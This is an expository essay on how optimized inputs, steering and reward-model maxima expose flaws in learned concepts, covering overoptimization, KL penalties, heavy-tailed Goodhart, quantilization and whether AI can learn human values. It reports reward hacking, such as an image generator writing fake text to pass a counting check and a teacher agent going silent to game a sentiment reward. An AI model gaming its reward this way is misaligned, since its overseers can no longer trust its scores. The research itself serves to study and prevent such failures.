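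For image classifiers, the highest-scoring images were often the least recognizable. These text features may differ because many of them respond to one word or a narrow set of words. Finding the word is hard, but people can then recognize it even when it is surrounded by gibberish. However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, and one rater was an author of the study. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt matched a known answer, not whether people could have worked out the answer from the prompt.

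An optimized prompt can also produce the right result through unusual processing in the intermediate layers. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a research page from George Washington University, pairs natural prompts with optimized ones and compares the next token that each layer's activity would predict. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts are similar in the early layers, differ in the middle and become similar again near the end. In GoogLeNet, too, the activity produced by optimized images resembled that produced by photographs of the same class only in the last third of the network.

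### Tokens that models had hardly seen

While working on prompt optimization, Rumbelow and Watkins accidentally discovered a set of tokens that caused strange behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3 (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). Asked to repeat one of them, a model might produce a different word, an evasive reply or an insult. They didn't find these tokens directly with the optimizer, but noticed them close to the average of all the token vectors while grouping the models' 50,257 tokens by their vectors (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023).

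Commenters on the forum copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the tokens to the usernames of people who posted vast numbers of comments in a Reddit group devoted to counting. The names were probably common enough in one collection of text to get their own tokens, but developers then trained the models on text that rarely or never contained them. The models therefore responded to these tokens almost arbitrarily. This reflects a gap in the training data, not a mistaken concept, but a search that can use any token may still find these. OpenAI appeared to fix the problem in ChatGPT within weeks, and later models mostly don't have it.

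### Forcing a feature above its normal range

Researchers can also skip the input and set a feature's activation themselves, which they call clamping or steering. If h is the activity of a layer, a is the feature's current activation and d is its direction, they replace h with

h + (c − a)d

where c is the value they want. In May 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers clamped the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

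A simplified example shows how a feature that usually has a small influence on the text can dominate it when clamped this strongly. Suppose the feature normally reaches at most 10, and each unit adds 0.2 to the logit for "bridge". At 10, the feature multiplies the odds of "bridge" by e², about 7. Clamped to 100, it multiplies them by e²⁰, about 485 million, which makes almost every other word very unlikely. Real models are not linear over such a range, so these numbers are only illustrative.

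Later in 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested steering on features related to social bias. Within a moderate range, steering changed the model's answers about bias with little effect on its general abilities. Beyond that range, the model's scores on standard knowledge tests fell. Steering some features also changed kinds of bias not covered by their labels, so what activates a feature only partly predicts its effects.

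Optimizing an input shows what can activate a feature, whereas clamping the feature shows how it affects the output, and the two can disagree. In the circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built, the input that maximizes a feather unit is a doughnut, but raising the unit directly would still push the network towards answering "feather". The diagonal feature in Stable Diffusion had the opposite problem, since turning it up produced no consistent diagonal.

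Clamping also has a disadvantage, because it can put a model into a state that no input would produce, whereas someone could type an optimized prompt, even though it may be gibberish. The bridge result therefore shows that the feature can affect how the model describes itself, but not that any conversation would have this effect.

### The best and worst one-word answers

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer, usually by treating the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

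1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. They then use the scores to train a language model. The reward model is therefore a learned concept of a good answer, and a search can look for the answers it rates highest.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided the usual problems of search by scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this with ten reward models, covering about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked highly on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

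The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for two models from the same developer. Their training used the same preference data.

| | Based on Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Based on Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Lowest | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", racial slurs | ".assertFalse" and other code, "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

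("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) Most of the top answers are reasonable, though a little sentimental. The second model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25. By the formula above, people would prefer "freedom" 53% of the time, so the winner depends on a tiny difference.

More troublingly, both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, alongside words for atrocities or broken code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to penalize words for minority groups because those words appeared disproportionately in the unsafe answers that people rejected. Like the arm on the dumbbell, this association helps to predict the training labels but doesn't belong in the concept.

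If a group's name scored low because the model rated the group as bad, the name should score high when the question asks for the worst thing ever. But when Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring two- or three-token answers, "Jews" appeared in answers to both this question and the original one. The model seems to penalize any mention of the group, which could still make a language model trained on its scores avoid harmless references to it.

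Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even though a word's frequency should have nothing to do with whether it is a good answer. The tendency remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and eight for the "worst" question after allowing for how positive or negative the words were.

A failed search can't explain these results, because there was no better token to find. But reward models learn mostly from full responses, so their scores for a bare word or a fragment of code may be poor extrapolations. The test is also a weak form of maximization, because it only picks the best of 256,000 existing tokens and doesn't construct new inputs as gradient ascent can.

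### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with people's judgements on a website where visitors see two things, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. More than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices among over 7,000 items. The reward models scored these items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

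On average, two reward models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the human ranking matched on about 65%. (The average rank correlations, Kendall's τ, were 0.55 and 0.29.) Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Others ranked "Compassion" or "Imagination" first, but the top item was "Sports bra" for one model and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, for another. The last two are the clearest cases of a learned value concept with a strange maximum, and again the search cannot explain them.

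| Item | People's rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the questions. People who rank the universe first may be thinking of importance, while "greatest" may suggest something admirable. The website also showed pictures, and its visitors are not a representative sample. These differences are less likely to explain why the models ranked "Black people" so low, or why most of them ranked the Holocaust well above last place, where people had put it. Among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, the models' order agreed with theirs only slightly more often than chance.

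### Longer answers

Christian and colleagues used a token-swap search to find longer answers for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the one-word question, "LOVE" scored 4.56, and putting it between asterisks, which mark bold type, nearly doubled the score to 9.05. When they dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, the top answer was ungrammatical praise of "authentic Love" that ended with "Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one of the top answers called the matter unmeasurable and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

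These high-scoring answers were strange but readable, and they exaggerated qualities people often reward, such as warmth, emphasis and confidence. The lowest-scoring answers looked meaningless, with long runs of symbols and code. But Christian and colleagues ran only a few searches on one model, and token-swap searches often get stuck, so there may be meaningless answers that score even higher than the readable ones.

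### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the original model's values remain. It used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions.

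They found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, even before any training on human preferences. To find the largest differences between two language models, one can rank every token by ln q − ln p, where p and q are its probabilities under each. But this ranking rewards junk. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ scores 9.2, while one that goes from 10% to 60% scores only 1.8. The 2026 study therefore used

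½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

which gives the first token almost nothing and the second 0.63. With this measure, going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" outranked "Love" in all 21 pairs of models, and "Love" was always one of the bottom two tokens. The raw ranking is another case in which the top result is an artifact of values too small to matter, and weighting by probability removes it.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference was repeatable and persisted through a surprising amount of training on human preferences. A reward model's top word therefore partly reflects the text its base model learned from, as well as people's stated preferences. If the language model comes from the same family, its prior may share this bias, and keeping the model close to that prior wouldn't correct it.

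## When does staying close to a learned prior protect against a flawed score?

A reward model can give a strange answer the highest score, as one did with "Sports bra", but developers rarely search for the single highest-scoring answer. They usually train a language model to score well and penalize it for moving away from its original behaviour, so the original model serves as the prior. How well this works depends largely on how big the score's errors are compared with how rarely the original model produces the outputs that trigger them.

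### From a penalty to the tilted distribution

Suppose we choose a distribution q over outputs to maximize the average score minus a penalty for distance from the prior:

J(q) = E_q[s(x)] − KL(q‖p)/β

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Both terms are averages over outputs drawn from q, so we can combine them:

J(q) = −(1/β) E_q[ln (q(x) / (p(x) exp(βs(x))))]

Let Z be the total of p(x)exp(βs(x)) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution, q*(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z, and the objective becomes

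J(q) = (ln Z)/β − KL(q‖q*)/β

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals q*, so the tilted distribution q* is the only optimum.

Developers use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they repeatedly sample answers from a language model and make those with high reward-model scores more likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and exp(βs(x)) as the evidence. (The paper's β is the penalty weight, which is 1/β here.) *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

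Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because people don't want a language model that can write only one text. They also distinguish two ways to fail: the tilted distribution may be a bad target, or training may not reach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training only approximates the target because nobody can list and reweight every possible response.

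### A score with one rare error

A small example shows how suddenly the protection can fail. Suppose a model produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs have a probability of 0.9, a score of 1 and a true value of 1. Better outputs have a probability of 0.1, a score of 2 and a true value of 2. Spurious outputs have a probability of one in a million, a score of 20 and a true value of −10. Under the prior, the correlation between score and true value is 0.995, so the score would look excellent in almost any test on samples drawn from the prior.

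| β | Mean score | Mean true value | Share of spurious outputs | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0001% | 0 nats |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.01% | 0.004 nats |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.2% | 0.12 nats |
| 1 | 19.9 | −9.9 | 99% | 13.7 nats |

A little tilting helps because it makes the better outputs more common. But tilting also multiplies the odds of a spurious output against an ordinary one by exp(19β). Spurious outputs are 900,000 times rarer than ordinary ones at first, and equally common at β = 0.72. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the outputs were steadily improving.

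If the spurious outputs scored 3 instead of 20, we could raise β to 5 and get a mean true value of 1.93. The prior can outweigh a modest error in the score of a rare output, but not if the error grows faster than the output's rarity can offset.

### Choosing the best of n samples

A simpler way to use a score is to draw n outputs from the prior and keep the one that scores highest. To find how far this moves the distribution, rank all possible outputs from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has a rank with density nu^(n−1). The KL divergence is then

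∫ nu^(n−1) ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9. Tied scores make the true figure lower, so the formula is an upper bound.

In the example, the best of 16 is a better output 81% of the time and a spurious one only 16 times in a million. Its mean true value is 1.81, well above anything that tilting achieved. Selecting it moves the distribution 1.4 nats. Tilting at β = 0.63 moves the distribution equally far but gives a mean true value of −0.24. Tilting does worse because it depends on how high the scores are, whereas selection depends only on their order. In selection, a spurious score of 20 is no more of an advantage than a score of 3. Selection also fails when there are enough candidates. With a million, 63% of the winners are spurious and the mean true value is −5.6.

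*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. In its experiments with language models, best-of-n comes close to that maximum across the whole range. In the three-output example, best-of-n falls far short of the maximum because it makes little use of the spurious outputs. Best-of-n's near-optimal results with real reward models therefore suggest that extreme scores on rare samples had little influence in those experiments.

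### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers need many measurements of true quality to find when a rising score stops meaning better answers, and these are expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

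The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

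Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so gains are smaller than they appear but never reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the proxy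 may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty was less encouraging than the theory. For a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle closer to the original model, which could prevent overoptimization but had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

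Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL divergence of 10 nats can reflect different amounts of optimization depending on the method. The gold model has limits too, since people might disagree with it and it may share errors with proxies of the same design.

Later studies found overoptimization in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compared models trained on gold and proxy rewards, and again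 found more exploitation of the proxy when the KL penalty was smaller.

### Image generators that wrote the answer

Developers can also tune image generators by reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues treated each denoising step of Stable Diffusion as an action and trained the model to maximize a reward for the finished image. Their objective did not penalize the model for diverging from the original.

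Some of the rewards were based simply on compressed file size. Rewarding large files led the model to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges, while rewarding small files led it to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. A reward for predicted aesthetic quality turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's training data, where the highest-rated images were mostly artworks.

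Another reward measured how well the picture matched the prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described the picture, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. The reward worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", though nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. Prompts that asked for a specific number of animals exposed a flaw in the reward. The generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

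LLaVA evidently treated the writing as evidence of six turtles, much as CLIP treated a note reading "iPod" as evidence of an iPod. The turtles are recognizable and the picture has not dissolved into noise, so the generator had kept much of what it had learned about images while exploiting the score. A KL penalty would have discouraged the change, but perhaps only slightly, because pictures with lettering are common on the web.

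### Errors with heavy tails

In the three-output example, the result depended on how high the rare scores were. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes this to the tail of the score's distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

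They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the prior, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The policy behaves like the prior almost all the time, but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose it produces outputs scoring above t with probability 10/t. These outputs then contribute at least 10 to the average score. If their probability under the prior is F(t), their cost in KL divergence is about

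(10/t) ln[(10/t) / F(t)]

The table compares a heavy tail with a light one.

| t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL if F(t) = 1/t³ | KL if F(t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in score while barely moving from the prior. If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy's true value may be no better than the prior's. In the derivation above, Z is infinite for every β greater than 0, so training has no tilted distribution to approach.

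Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error instead has light tails and is independent of the true value, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit. Neither theorem establishes which policy training will find.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random token sequences and of ordinary responses were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random sequences was ambiguous. They also used a token-swap search to find high-scoring text for the larger model. The best text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats from the prior and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The penalty therefore works extremely well against that kind of gibberish. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts,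 so heavy tails could still exist.

If these reward models have light tails, Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for outputs more than 1 from the mean, but for the rest it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. Yet nearly all outputs that score above 6 are mediocre ones with a lucky error, because a true value above 6 occurs only once in a billion. However high we set the threshold, the average true value of the winners never rises much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

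Capping the score makes its tail light, but this can create a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose capped reward doesn't reflect the size of huge gains or losses.

### Limiting how much likelier an output can become

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes quantilization, which Taylor studied in 2016, as closely related to a KL penalty. A quantilizer ranks outputs by score and samples from the top fraction f of the prior. For example, drawing only from adults above 185 cm is quantilization with f = 0.067.

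Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. For any harm c(x) that is never negative, this means

E_q[c(x)] ≤ E_p[c(x)] / f

The bound holds however wrong the score is. In the three-output example, a quantilizer with f = 0.05 produces spurious outputs 20 times in a million, and its mean true value is almost 2. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. Tilting has no such limit unless the score is bounded. At β = 1, tilting made the spurious outputs nearly a million times as likely.

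A guarantee against harm doesn't ensure any improvement over the prior. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting only samples that score above a threshold. They proved that if the score's error is independent of the true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected samples returns to the prior's average as the threshold rises. A strict quantilizer would then be fairly safe, but on average little better than sampling from the prior.

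The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a program quantilizes each of ten steps separately with f = 0.05, some sequences of actions can become 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely. The guarantee depends, too, on how rarely the prior produces harmful outputs. If one in a thousand is harmful, making harmful outputs 20 times as likely would raise that to one in fifty.

### When the prior is an imitation

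The prior is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes a KL penalty unreliable for advanced systems.

Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, so the imitator rarely gives a low probability to what people do. But we would need KL(policy‖people) to be small to be sure that an optimized policy behaves acceptably. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and infinity from people.

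Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some simple event happens for the first time, then switch to maximizing a particular reward. Until the event happens, this explanation predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary one, in which people never switch, so no amount of data can favour either. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the explanation about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that switches then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

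The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

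With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but later ones used little because Mixtral assigned a high probability to silence once it had become the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the conversations and preferred Mixtral's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85%.

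A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to adopt behaviour that Mixtral would show in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. They recommend limiting the total KL divergence over a whole conversation, because the average per token looks small once the policy has settled into a pattern that adds little divergence with each token. The experiment shows that a policy can stay close to an imitator while behaving in a way that few people would. However, silence is far from a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event.

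The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, staying close to this imitator also means staying close to the people, but no practical version of it exists.

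### A different measure of distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep a penalty but change how it measures distance. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the original policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the original policy's. By this definition, tilting at β = 0.5 in the three-output example is already reward hacking, since it reduces the mean true value from 1.10 to 1.02.

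They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(q(x)/p(x) − 1)²]

Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of probabilities where KL takes the logarithm, so it increases far more when a rare output becomes common. The best of 16, which gave the good result, and tilting at β = 0.63, which gave the bad one, were both 1.4 nats from the prior in KL, but their chi-squared divergences were 5.7 and about 16,000.

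A short argument shows why the measure suits the problem. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, and we measure both in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Moving from p to q can change the remainder's average by at most the square root of (1 − r²)χ². It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

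Maximizing the right-hand side can therefore never lead to reward hacking, because leaving the policy unchanged already gives zero. The weaker the correlation r, the stronger the penalty has to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Estimating r requires measuring the true reward on at least some of the original policy's behaviour.

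Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just which actions they choose. A small difference in steering can put a car in a different lane or off the road, and a penalty based only on actions may be the same for both outcomes.

They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy was the cars' average speed and the true reward was shorter total commuting time. In all the environments, penalizing the situations reached gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often did better. Kwa and colleagues note that changing what KL compares, without replacing KL, would not solve the problem with heavy tails.

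### Good outputs that are rare under the prior

Staying close to a prior suppresses rare successes as well as rare mistakes. If the one-in-a-million outputs in the example had a true value of 20, matching their score, tilting at β = 0.25 would still produce them only about once in 9,000 attempts. The same constraint that prevented harm earlier would then lose nearly all of the possible benefit.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) calculates how much staying close to the original model limits improvement for image generators with a pass-or-fail reward. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the odds of a correct image are e^β times what they were under the original model. If the original model succeeds once in a million attempts, β = 3 raises this to about once in 50,000. Picking the best of 16 samples from the original model would succeed about 16 times in a million.

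Black and colleagues' generator initially never drew "a dolphin riding a bike" successfully in their tests. Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there would have been no successful images to reward. The generator learned to draw it only because they trained it on many similar prompts at once. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their cautious imitator, which might prevent a system from reaching the highest levels of superhuman performance.

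*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training is near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower the average reward after the penalty. The tilted distribution is the only optimum, so any departure from it lowers this average. The reduction may be worth accepting, because a rare disaster has little effect on the average when the score rates it only slightly below an ordinary output.

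*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair it. It recommends improving the reward first, and cites two projects from 2025 that successfully trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. In one, the rewards came from fixed rules instead of a learned model. The other project's developers argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. When a rule can reliably check an answer, an unusual answer that passes is probably correct, so the penalty mainly limits improvement. When the score is learned, an unusual answer that scores well may still be wrong, because the score may be unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

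## Does the maximized face count against the claim that AI can learn human values?

Images that maximize an ordinary network's score often don't look to people like what the network was scoring. Whether this bears on AI learning human values depends on how an AI system would use the values it had learned. Strange maxima would matter a great deal if the system searched for the future that scored highest on those values, but much less if it produced plans resembling ones that people already approve of.

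### Boredom and noses

In Grace's summary of Yudkowsky's 2009 argument, a system that valued everything people do except avoiding boredom might repeat one otherwise perfect moment forever.

Suppose we have ten days to fill, one activity per day. Ten activities give 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 unit of enjoyment the first time, and each repetition gives half as much as the time before. The best plan does the top three activities twice and the next four once, for a total of 62.5 units. If we leave boredom out of the calculation, the best plan seems to be ten days of the top activity, which looks like 100 units but is worth about 20.

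Grace objects that this is an odd meaning of "fragile". The argument shows what happens when a component of value drops to zero, but a system trained on a lot of data is more likely to get each component slightly wrong. In the example, suppose a planner has learned that each repetition keeps 60% of the enjoyment, when the true figure is 50%. It then chooses a plan that is really worth 62.0 units, almost as much as the best plan.

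She makes the same point by comparing values with faces. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. She guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning changed the method. She showed eight generated faces without selecting the best, and all had noses. The only badly wrong face she remembered seeing was made of neon green goo.

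The best-known reply was that this would be reassuring only once the image that a network rated most face-like looked human. That reply raises a different possibility from a missing nose. Suppose the planner handles boredom correctly but can also choose an eleventh activity, which is worthless and never appeared in its training data. If its value function rates that activity at 1,000 units, the planner would spend seven of the ten days on it.

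| Method of planning | True value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Maximize the true values | 62.5 |
| Maximize, with repeats keeping 60% | 62.0 |
| Copy people who do each activity once | 55 |
| Maximize, with one unfamiliar activity overrated | 27 |
| Maximize, with boredom left out | 20 |

No component of value is missing in the fourth row, so a learned concept can include everything important and still have a terrible maximum. Copying people avoids this problem because people never do the eleventh activity. The generated faces are evidence that networks don't leave out important parts, but not evidence about the maximum.

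### What counts as a small error

Grace argues that training on human values should give a system values close to ours, and that more data should bring them closer. She says she can't describe a value function that is very close to a human one but disastrous. A slightly different concept of justice, or slightly more weight on satisfaction than on joy, doesn't sound like a catastrophe to her.

A short proof supports her if the learned values are close to the true ones everywhere. Let U be the true value function and V the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x is the best future according to V and y is the best according to U, then

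U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

The plan that maximizes V is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best plan. However, training usually makes the error small on average over the training examples, which is a much weaker condition than keeping it below ε for every plan. If the overrated activity appeared in one ordinary plan in a billion, its error of 1,000 would add only a millionth of a unit to the average error. But ε would be at least 1,000, so the bound would be too loose to be useful.

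More data of the same kind reduces the average error, but may do little to reduce the error in situations the data almost never includes. Robust training targets the largest error, but only across the input changes its designers allow. Much of the disagreement about "small" differences in values is therefore about whether the error is small on average or small everywhere.

Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Leaving the long-run future to an AI system whose values fell within this range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to another person. Critics reply that the range may look narrow only because nobody maximizes their values very far. Two people who agree about nearly every ordinary choice might want completely different things if they could rearrange the universe. If so, strong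 maximization would be dangerous with another person's values too, and Grace accepts that anyone who expects such a large loss has a more general problem than AI.

### Testing the claim about faces

The reply about the most face-like image includes the prediction that the image wouldn't look human. Results on other classes suggest this would be right for an ordinary classifier and a plain gradient search. Images evolved to activate monkeys' face neurons are also some evidence for it.

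But the prediction doesn't hold for every network and search. Croce and colleagues obtained recognizable images of famous people from robust CLIP, and Kazemi and colleagues did so from ordinary CLIP with a regularized search. Neither group could show that its search had found the true maximum, so the most face-like image for these networks remains unknown.

Critics also mention GANs. If engineers stop updating the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator eventually finds a defect and produces faces that are obviously wrong to people. Defenders of the face comparison object that normal training updates both networks. The critics reply that engineers avoid freezing the discriminator because it fails, and that it fails because a strong search is relying on a model that is accurate only on familiar inputs. Protein design is a more practical case, because its purpose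 is to find proteins that don't exist yet. Searching for the protein with the highest score from a trained predictor has reportedly produced useless designs too.

The two sides mostly agree about how these networks behave, but disagree about which part of an image generator corresponds to learned values. A generator turns random numbers into faces, and its success shows that a network can model typical faces. A value function scores possible futures, and its scores must be reliable even for futures chosen for their high scores.

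### Whether anyone needs to maximize

One defence of the comparison is that a company could train a planner the way engineers train a face generator. To raise a factory's profits, it would collect good plans and train a model to produce more like them. The model would occasionally produce a bad plan, as a face generator occasionally produces a malformed face, but the maximum would do no harm because nobody would search for it. The ordinary face that a GAN tends to produce from the zero vector is also harmless, but it is weak evidence of what a scorer rates highest.

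Critics reply that people want a value function so they can use it to make choices. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognize one, and sampling typical essays won't provide that. Current practice partly supports the critics, since developers already train language models to score highly on reward models, although they usually limit how far the optimization goes.

Pure imitation also limits what a system can achieve. Suppose a model that imitates human planners would solve some difficult problem once in a billion attempts. We could generate billions of plans and keep those that a grader accepts. But if the grader wrongly accepts one in every million bad plans, it would accept about 1,000 bad plans for every good one. Even with an ordinary generator, the result would depend on how reliable the grader is for very rare plans.

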